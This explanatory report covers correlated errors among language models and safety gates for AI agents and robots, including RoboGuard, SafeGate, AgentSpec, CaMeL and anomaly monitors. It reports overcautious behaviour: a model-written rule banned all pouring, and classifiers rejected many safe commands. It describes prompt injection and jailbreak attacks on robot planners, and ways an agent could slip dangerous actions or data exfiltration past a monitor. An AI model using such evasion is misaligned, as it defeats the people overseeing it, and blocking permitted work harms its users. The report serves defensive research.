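At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as only 2.6 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when one hidden factor influences all the models, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below a certain level, however many models vote. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the hidden factor produces a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives an error rate of about 3.5% for a majority vote of unlimited models.

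### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares or combines their outputs. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system that had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating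 Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such overlaps to ambiguities that programmers resolved in the same way, common design strategies and similar patterns of reasoning.

The programmers need not have copied one another, or even have been taught the same methods. A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in which failures coincide simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

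mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The variance measures how much the difficulty varies across inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that one program in ten fails on each of the other 1%. An average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0001% of inputs, but the actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%, a hundred times higher. A majority of three such programs would be wrong on about 0.028% of inputs. This is slightly worse than in the earlier example, even though nobody has built in any shared errors here.

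The model also suggests a way out. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989 to programs that come from different methods, so that an input has one difficulty, θ_A, for the first method and another, θ_B, for the second. The chance that both programs fail becomes

(mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence would predict. Whether two teams find the same inputs difficult therefore matters more than whether they spoke to each other.

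*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the Knight and Leveson test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Most of the programs never failed, but 18 failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs and one on more than 10,000. Groups of programs failed on the same inputs, including programs written by different agents and in different programming languages. Joint failures were relatively less concentrated in the whole collection than among programs in any one language, so variety helped a little.

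### How alike language models' mistakes are

Several companies may train their language models on much of the same public text, which is a reason to expect the models to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors in three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions on one and 71 models answered 14,042 on the other. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

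When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Agreement was 2 to 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

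Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models are likely to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. The reason for the agreement hardly matters in a vote, because a tempting wrong answer still attracts votes. Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem, because two models that are both right would appear to share a mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study where 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. About 5.5% of the items had suspect reference answers, but removing them changed the models' average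 error on each item by only about 5%.

In the same study, repeated answers from one model were scattered almost independently around that model's average for the question. But the models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction, with correlations between models of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme items. Averaging many answers from one model therefore removes the scatter but not the error it shares with other models.

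Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how this overlap changes as models improve. Good models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for accuracy with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Zero means no more agreement than that, and 1 is the maximum. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its band. On two sets of difficult questions, κ rose with accuracy, so better models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the rise. The cause remains open, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

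*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems to measure how often they all fail at once, and included newer models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few faulty reference answers would noticeably change the measured rate.

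Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often the whole group fails together. For example, suppose models A and B are each wrong half the time, independently. If model C is wrong whenever exactly one of A and B is wrong, and right otherwise, all three never fail together. If C is instead wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, all three fail together a quarter of the time. In both cases C is wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated.

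On two sets of questions, Chen found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between models from different families in a smaller pool of 15 models. Between models from the same family, the averages were 0.53 and 0.40. The earlier example, in which three models shared a fifth of their errors, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. But benchmark questions are far harder than the routine decisions in that example, so the measured correlations may not apply to those decisions.

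Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. By comparison, if 15 models made errors independently and each was right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

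Some evidence is more favourable to voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the error correlation within committees of different models was low enough for voting to work in practice. It also describes committees as effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. This is plausible because an attack written for one model may fail on another, whereas all the models may get a hard question wrong. Chen also finds that a group of different models does better than repeated answers from one model when the models are about equally good.

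### One model reviewing another

In review, unlike voting, a model sees a proposal and only has to accept or reject it. The reviewer may accept an error that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One version of the Chinese model Qwen marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

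*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a review system designed with this problem in mind, for software agents that change a company's cloud computers, for example by deleting old backups or opening a firewall. An agent may have permission to delete a folder but not realise that it holds the only usable backup.

The agent cannot make the change itself, so it submits a written proposal, the conditions that must remain true afterwards, and a record of the evidence it used. The system picks two, four or seven reviewers depending on how much damage it estimates the change could do. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read data but not alter anything. The system weights their votes by past reliability, and certain roles can veto a proposal. A gate carries out the change only if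 the votes meet the threshold and carry valid digital signatures. As long as the gate and its keys are intact, the signatures prevent anyone from skipping the review, but they do not ensure that the review is correct.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios. The main results come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes that they had set aside, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
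|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel with roles and vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Copies of one model did no better than a single model checking itself, which fits the evidence on shared errors. The mixed panel gave only about two approvals in 600 unsafe trials, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of variety. The copies were all of a compact model, while the mixed panel could also draw on two of the strongest kinds of model available, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers. In a preliminary test, giving the reviewers generic roles raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%, so telling each reviewer what to look for may matter as much as using different models.

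The fixed rules were also at a disadvantage because they received only the request and its basic details. He and Yu labelled the scenarios by running deterministic tests on the complete information and then checking the labels themselves. A conventional checker with the complete information might have caught many of the unsafe changes.

He and Yu also resampled the reviewers' results to simulate different amounts of correlation. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at a correlation of 1. The resampling tests the voting rule, not the reviewers' response to new dangers. All the scenarios came from a limited set of templates, so 0.3% is not an estimate for hazards the templates omit. The median review took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk, which is acceptable for changing a firewall but far too slow to stop a robot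 arm that is about to hit a post.

If any of three reviewers can veto a change, a dangerous change gets through only when all three miss it. Reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous changes would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, but about 2% if all three shared a fifth of their misses. False alarms also add up. If each reviewer independently blocks 2% of safe changes by mistake, together they block nearly 6%.

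### Which differences reduce shared errors

Asking the same model again helps with accidental slips, as in the Towers of Hanoi, but does little for mistakes the model makes consistently. Changing the prompt may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* describes a failed attempt to make errors less alike in competition mathematics by giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

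Choosing models from different companies or families has had only a small measured effect, although different training data should help more. Chen's correlations fell only from 0.53 to 0.46 and from 0.40 to 0.38, and the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Neither study can show what separate training data would do, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. It still makes sense not to count closely related models as separate voters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote, because a large family of near-identical models otherwise has many votes but contributes little more than one independent answer.

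Using different inputs helps with errors that more reasoning cannot correct. If three language models look at the same photograph of the bleach bottle and the crack is too small to see, they may all send the bottle to bin A. A moisture sensor under the belt could detect the leak. A scale would show that the crate weighs 18 kilograms even if the database lists 12. Each device has its own difficult cases, such as poor light for a camera and vibration for a scale, and this difference lowers the covariance in the Littlewood and Miller formula. None of the studies of language models discussed here measures the effect directly.

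Checking a language model's output with a different kind of mechanism has the strongest support. In the Blocks World experiment, a second copy of GPT-4 approved 38 invalid plans that VAL would have rejected. Grosvenor and colleagues make the same argument for GURU's physics programs and rules engine. They cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

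Even so, different mechanisms can fail together if they depend on the same information. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, just as VAL and a language model may both rely on one description of the roller table. A designer who wants the second mechanism to catch what the first misses therefore has to check where each gets its facts and rules, as well as how each works.

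## Rules and classifiers that screen each action

What a gate can catch depends on the information it receives. It receives at least one proposed action, such as "release the bleach over bin A", and may also receive a map of the surroundings, the rest of the plan, a record of earlier actions, or the source of each piece of information.

The gate can allow, change or refuse the action, or order a halt. In several systems, it can also hold the action until a person answers a question.

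A monitor can screen each proposed action with written rules or with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The classifier may be a small network trained for the job or a general language model with a prompt that describes what to refuse. Some designs combine rules and models by having a language model write rules for the situation at hand, which a conventional program then enforces.

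### RoboGuard: from general rules to specific ones

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a combined design that checks the plans a language model writes for a mobile robot.

Before the robot starts work, its designer lists the actions it can perform and supplies a few general rules in ordinary language. The three rules in the main tests were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of regions, the paths between them, and the objects and people in each.

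A second language model, called the "root-of-trust" model, receives the rules and the current map. It applies each rule to the map, reasoning step by step in writing. It never receives the user's instructions, so a hostile prompt that misleads the planner does not reach it.

The trusted model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The notation can state that something must always hold, must eventually happen, or must not happen until something else has. If region 1 is a hazardous area, the model writes

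G(!goto(region_1)),

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". The robot must therefore never go to region 1. Each basic statement names an action the robot can perform and a place or object on the map. A robot with one action, "go to", and a map of two regions has only two basic statements to build rules from.

For the warehouse arm, the equivalent would be a rule never to put the bleach in bin A. The original warehouse system had no way to produce such a rule.

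A conventional program then combines all the rules and converts them into an automaton, a set of states with fixed transitions between them. The bleach rule needs only two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken". The automaton starts in "rule kept". Gripping, lifting and moving the bottle don't change the state, but releasing the bottle into bin A changes it permanently to "rule broken". The program goes through the plan one step at a time and accepts it only if the automaton finishes in an acceptable state.

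Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last stage as producing a safe plan that follows the original as closely as possible. If a robot's plan were to inspect four rooms, one of them forbidden, the closest safe plan would presumably visit the other three. The simpler procedure they publish returns the proposed plan unchanged if it satisfies the safety rules. Otherwise it returns the rules themselves, and something else has to find a plan that obeys them.

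The paper proves that this stage is sound, so it always enforces the trusted model's rules, right or wrong, whatever the planner proposes.

### How well RoboGuard worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and spying on someone. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried each one in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per type of prompt. The planner and the trusted model were both GPT-4o.

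| Type of request | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Hostile prompt prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Hostile prompt prepared with full access to RoboGuard's workings | Not measured | 5.2% |

The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but there were only ten and they were simple, such as counting the chairs in a room. On a real wheeled robot, the hostile prompts succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. If the trials were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8% for RoboGuard.

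Since the program enforces the rules exactly, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the trusted model, which sometimes left out a rule or wrote the wrong one. In some trials, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of simulated offices, the failure rate was 4.3% with the written reasoning and 12.8% without it.

The trusted model also depends on the map. In one trial on the real robot, the planner was ordered to find a person and run into them. At first the map was empty, so RoboGuard wrote no rules and let the robot explore. When the robot's sensors detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot away. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written that rule. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would make RoboGuard fail. The planner uses the same map, so a single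 mapping error could mislead both. This is another example of a common-cause failure.

### Safety contracts for a single task

RoboGuard uses the map to write rules about places and actions. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which starts earlier, with the user's command. Before planning begins, a language model considers the command by itself, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers the action would leave behind, such as an object on the floor someone could trip over. It must also list any important information it lacks.

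The next stage matches each hazard to a human-written template that states how to prevent it. The system then applies fixed rules to the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as when someone tells the robot to throw a knife at a person. If an important fact is missing, it asks the user for it. If a hazard has no template, it holds the command and asks for a new template.

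Unlike the checker in the roller-table example, SafeGate can therefore report a missing rule, but only if its language model has identified the hazard.

If the command passes, the system combines the templates into a task safety contract. A guard is a condition that must be true before a particular action. An invariant must hold throughout the task, and the monitor checks it after every action. An abort condition describes a danger that must never arise, and the monitor checks for it before and after every action. A small contract for putting away the bleach might look like this:

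| Part of the contract | When the monitor checks it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on "release" | Before releasing an item | The bin below contains nothing that reacts with the item |
| Invariant | After every action | The arm is holding no more than 15 kilograms |
| Abort condition | Before and after every action | A person is within 1 metre of the gripper |

The first plan has four steps: grip the bottle, lift it, move it over bin A, and release it. Before the arm moves, a program works through the plan and records what should be true after each step. By the fourth step, the arm would be holding bleach over a bin that contains limescale remover. The guard fails, and the program reports the step, the action and the broken condition. The planner then proposes bin B, which is empty, and this plan passes.

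While the arm is carrying the bottle, a worker drops a tub of limescale remover into bin B, and a camera updates the system's record of the bin's contents. The monitor checks the guard again just before the arm releases the bottle. The guard now fails, so the monitor halts the task.

The planner might next suggest bin C, which is safe, but the monitor rejects this too. Obi and colleagues make the halt "absorbing", which means that the monitor rejects every action after a halt. The planner therefore cannot get an action through by giving reasons for it or by trying one action after another. The disadvantage is that the arm stays where it is, with a leaking bottle above the limescale remover, until a person deals with it.

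The monitor also does not check the abort condition during a movement. If the arm takes four seconds to reach bin B and a worker comes within a metre after the first second, the next check comes three seconds later. Faster controls on the motors have to protect the worker until then.

### What the SafeGate results measure

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages, which decide whether to accept a command, on a benchmark of 230 commands. They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with a similar rule-based system called SELP, and with two general language models used as classifiers.

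| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands held for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as classifier | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate has the best balance on clearly safe and clearly unsafe commands. The 0% comes from 100 unsafe commands, so a true rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. For ambiguous commands, the right response was to ask for more information, which SafeGate did less than a third of the time (last column). Obi and colleagues think it settled some of the other ambiguous commands by reasoning, but they also say this part of the system needs more work.

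In the SafeGate study, RoboGuard accepted 39% of unsafe commands, although it had let through only about 2% of unsafe plans in its developers' own tests. The two figures are compatible because the tests differed. RoboGuard's developers tested it on plans, mostly for openly malicious requests, whereas the SafeGate study tested it on commands, many of which were dangerous only because of the circumstances. In a separate simulation, RoboGuard accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, including all 20 in which the danger came from missing information or from what the robot would leave behind. SafeGate blocked all 30. Obi and colleagues designed both SafeGate and the tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

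The contracts are a clear design, but little measured evidence supports them so far. None of these figures measures the contracts. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts and the halt on a real robot and describe the invariants as a useful shield, but they report no miss rate or false alarm rate.

### AgentSpec: a language for writing rules

Software agents need similar rules, because a language model that can run programs can also delete files or send money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check, and a response to enforce.

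Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague is also called Bob. An AgentSpec rule could have "transfer" as its trigger, "the recipient is not a family member" as its condition, and "ask the user before sending the money" as its response. AgentSpec can also stop the agent, carry out an action prepared in advance, or have the language model reconsider. Rules can apply before an action, after its result comes back, or when the agent finishes its task.

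Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents controlling a simulated household robot. With AgentSpec, the robot carried out no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without it. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules may have prevented roughly 7% of the safe tasks that the robot would otherwise have completed.

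One rule for pouring liquids covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. It lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. A list of permitted targets is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it rules out any object that nobody thought of, though this also blocks some harmless actions. The rule checks only the target, so it would allow the robot to pour bleach on a houseplant.

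For agents that write and run code, Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of risky programs. Across their categories, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The 90% figure appears to leave out two categories in which the code did not contain the fault that the prompt had asked for. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

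They had also written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show how well rules catch dangers that their authors know about. To see whether a language model could write the rules instead, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. In other words, 96% of the tasks that the rules stopped were dangerous, but the rules stopped only 71% of the dangerous tasks. (Elsewhere the paper gives 96% as the share of dangerous tasks stopped, which contradicts the recall figure.)

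The faulty rules either missed unsafe actions or blocked safe ones. A rule about lighted candles did not check whether the robot was holding one, and a rule about deleting important system files recognised only files like those in the examples. When instructed to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, o1 banned all pouring. The gap in the candle rule would be harder to notice than the ban, as with a plan checker's missing preconditions.

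### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

Rules about actions do not deal with prompt injection, in which a software agent follows instructions hidden in a stranger's text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses this by controlling which information can influence the agent's choice of actions.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a set of messages and sends him a note about a meeting. CaMeL handles this task with two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code one step at a time.

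The "privileged" model receives only the user's request, not the messages. It writes a three-step program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address, and sends the note. The "quarantined" model reads the messages and extracts the address, but it cannot use tools or add steps to the program. The agent will therefore do only these three things, whatever a stranger has written in the messages.

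A stranger could still change the address that the quarantined model extracts, so the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter does not send the note, because the address came from messages that anyone could have written.

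The labels show where the address came from but not whether it is correct, so the refusal protects the user if the address is false but also stops the note if it is correct.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, with "comparable task performance". A later test by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that CaMeL reduces performance more than this. They ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, it allowed the plan to run, but the plan did not do what the user wanted, a failure that a stronger model might have avoided. CaMeL's policies blocked the remaining 26 tasks, more than a quarter of the total.

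*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well CaMeL protects systems where one agent gives work to others. The researchers switched off the policies to test only the separation of instructions from data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The separation is incomplete because one agent may include untrusted text in its instructions to another, which then treats that text as trusted. The researchers also built a version that keeps the labels when information passes between agents, and no attack succeeded against it. This version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest language models.

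CaMeL can protect against an injection that nobody has seen before, because it doesn't need to recognise the attack. It helps much less if the user's own request is dangerous, or if the privileged model misunderstands the request and writes a harmful program.

### Written rules compared with model judgement

In the SafeGate comparison, the rule-based systems and the classifiers made opposite errors. SELP and RoboGuard accepted many unsafe commands because no rule covered the danger. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted no unsafe commands, but GPT-4o held up or rejected about half of the safe ones and Gemini nearly nine-tenths, and even half is enough to make a classifier hard to use. Both models are old and each had only one prompt, so a newer model or a different prompt could change the balance between the two kinds of error.

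A mistake in a written rule is repeatable, so an engineer who finds it can add a condition and test it. A language model's errors are harder to predict because they can depend on the wording of its prompt and on its settings. Ravichandran and colleagues raised the temperature of RoboGuard's trusted model, which makes its output more varied. The failure rate stayed at 4.3% when the model reasoned in writing first, but rose from 12.8% to 25.7% when it did not. An engineer could not have predicted this increase by reading the rules and maps, which had not changed.

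Rules are also quicker. AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check its conditions, while a classifier based on a large language model must call that model at least once for every action it judges. It therefore makes sense to use rules for the clear cases and the classifier for actions that the rules don't cover. This saves time, but the classifier can't catch a harmful action that a rule mistakenly allowed unless it also checks the actions that rules allow.

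### Harm spread over many steps

Both methods can fail if they judge each action separately. Suppose the warehouse has a rule against putting bleach into a bin that contains acid. The arm first puts the bleach into an empty bin, which the rule allows. It then puts the limescale remover, which is an acid, into the same bin. The rule applies only to adding bleach, so it allows this as well.

A better rule would cover the whole sequence of actions, so that once bleach has gone into a bin, no acid may go in until someone has emptied it. The gate could enforce this if it kept a record of earlier actions. Temporal logic is well suited to such rules, and Nikolaou and colleagues use it to check an agent's complete program before the first step runs.

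Their system, CaMeLoT, adds this check to CaMeL. They tested it on an agent that investigates security alerts in a company. Their rules required the agent, for example, to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and to close or pass on every incident report it opened. They wrote seven faulty programs, each of which broke one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL that checked one action at a time caught only one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the cases to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can catch kinds of faults that CaMeL can't, but not how often such faults occur.

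A gate that checks only for forbidden actions will not catch the unclosed report, because every action the agent takes is acceptable. The fault is that the agent never closes the report.

CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program in advance, could reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL used in AgentDojo. The other six depended on facts known only while the program runs. CaMeLoT must also allow for a loop repeating any number of times, which can make it reject a safe program.

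Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so a monitor has to judge the sequence as it grows. An agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder, compress it, give it an ordinary name and upload it to a website the company uses every day. A classifier is more likely to recognise that customer data is leaving the company if it receives all four actions than if it receives only the upload.

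The designer also has to decide when a suspicious sequence should suspend the agent. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in 200, and a typical job takes 200 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the job is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰,

or about 63%. A system that suspended the agent at the first alarm would interrupt most harmless jobs. If it refused each flagged action but suspended the agent only after the third, it would interrupt about 8% of them. In practice the errors would probably cluster, because an unusual but harmless job may contain many actions that look suspicious for the same reason.

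Suspending a misbehaving agent only at the third alarm gives it more chances to find an action that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions, an agent that tries two different ones before it is suspended has up to a 19% chance of getting at least one through. A designer can reduce this risk by suspending the agent immediately for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only backup, and waiting for the third alarm only for other actions.

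## Monitors that recognise unfamiliar situations

A gate checks each action against what the system knows about its surroundings, but the system may identify every object correctly and still misunderstand the situation. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes two such failures in Tesla cars. In one, a car was behind a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights coming towards the driver. In the other, pictures of stop signs on billboards made cars brake unnecessarily.

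The object detector correctly identified the traffic lights on the lorry, but the car's software had no way to represent the fact that a traffic light on a lorry doesn't control traffic. Elhafsi and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things. An engineer could write a rule about traffic lights on lorries, but only after thinking of the case, and the next anomaly would need a different rule.

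### Asking a language model about the scene

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that recognises unfamiliar situations without needing a list of them. Twice a second, an object detector turns the car's camera image into a short description, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A program puts the description into a prompt with some worked examples. A language model then assesses whether each object is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, and whether the car can drive safely near it. The model then labels the scene normal or anomalous.

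The monitor was tested in a driving simulator, where the anomalies made the car stop in dangerous places such as the middle of a junction. It used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now very old. The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies but raised false alarms on 22% of 1,585 ordinary observations. The false alarm rate was 46% on drives past ordinary traffic lights.

Many of these errors began in the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false alarm rate fell to 8%. At two observations a second, that averages about one false alarm every six seconds, although the alarms would probably come in clusters. The researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view, even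 if that was too late to brake.

Two conventional detectors did much worse on the same anomalies. One, which measures how uncertain the object detector is, caught 30%. The other, which measures how different an image looks from past images, caught 48%. When the task was to detect the object detector's own mistakes, the uncertainty measure caught 80% and the language model 9%, with false alarm rates above 40% for both. The two methods are weak on different cases, which is useful when combining monitors.

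A second experiment shows that an anomaly may be a poor sign of danger. A robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while a lookalike object, such as a spatula with a square purple head, lay on the table. The language model flagged the object in 86% of 250 trials, in good agreement with human judgement. But it flagged the object in 83% of the trials where the arm failed and 90% of those where it succeeded, so the flags did not help predict failure.

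### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the monitor's work between two models. A small, fast model first tests whether a scene is unfamiliar. A large, slow language model then judges whether the scene is dangerous, but only if it is unfamiliar.

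The fast test uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually hundreds long, that a neural network produces from pieces of text. The network is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so "a parcel on the belt" gets nearly the same numbers as "a box on the conveyor". Producing an embedding is much quicker than writing an answer, because a language model has to run again for every word or part of a word it writes.

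Before the robot starts work, engineers collect descriptions of situations that it handled well and store their embeddings. During operation, the monitor computes the embedding *e* of the current scene and compares it with every stored embedding *e*ᵢ. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is the negative of the highest similarity:

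*s* = −max [ (*e*ᵢ · *e*) / (|*e*ᵢ| |*e*|) ].

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and the bars mean length. A score close to −1 means the robot has seen something very similar before, and a higher score means the scene is less familiar.

In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, the warehouse arm has three stored situations and meets two new ones. Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so the similarity between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

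| Item on the belt | Embedding | Closest stored item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box (stored) | (1, 0) | Padded envelope | −0.96 |
| Padded envelope (stored) | (0.96, 0.28) | Cardboard box | −0.96 |
| Crate of tins (stored) | (0.8, 0.6) | Padded envelope | −0.94 |
| Tub of screws (new) | (0.6, 0.8) | Crate of tins | −0.96 |
| Leaking bleach bottle (new) | (0, 1) | Crate of tins | −0.60 |

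For the bleach bottle, the similarity to the crate is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its similarities to the envelope and the box are lower, at 0.28 and 0, so the score is −0.6.

The monitor also needs a threshold. AESOP scores each stored situation against only the others, because it would match itself perfectly, and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of these scores. At the 95% quantile, which Sinha and colleagues used in most of their tests, at least 95% of the stored situations score at or below the threshold. With only three stored situations, the threshold must be the highest of their scores, −0.94. The tub of screws scores below it and passes, while the bleach bottle scores well above it and triggers an alarm.

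The quantile sets the false alarm rate only roughly. If new ordinary scenes resemble the stored ones, about 5% of them will exceed the threshold. Sinha and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, a more careful way to set thresholds from past data, could give firmer control over the error rates.

### How well small models detect anomalies

Sinha and colleagues first tested the fast detector on written descriptions for three kinds of robot. One was a warehouse robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt, and its anomalies included a leaking bleach bottle. The hardest set involved an air taxi, which had to treat a single flying bird as ordinary but a swarming flock as an anomaly.

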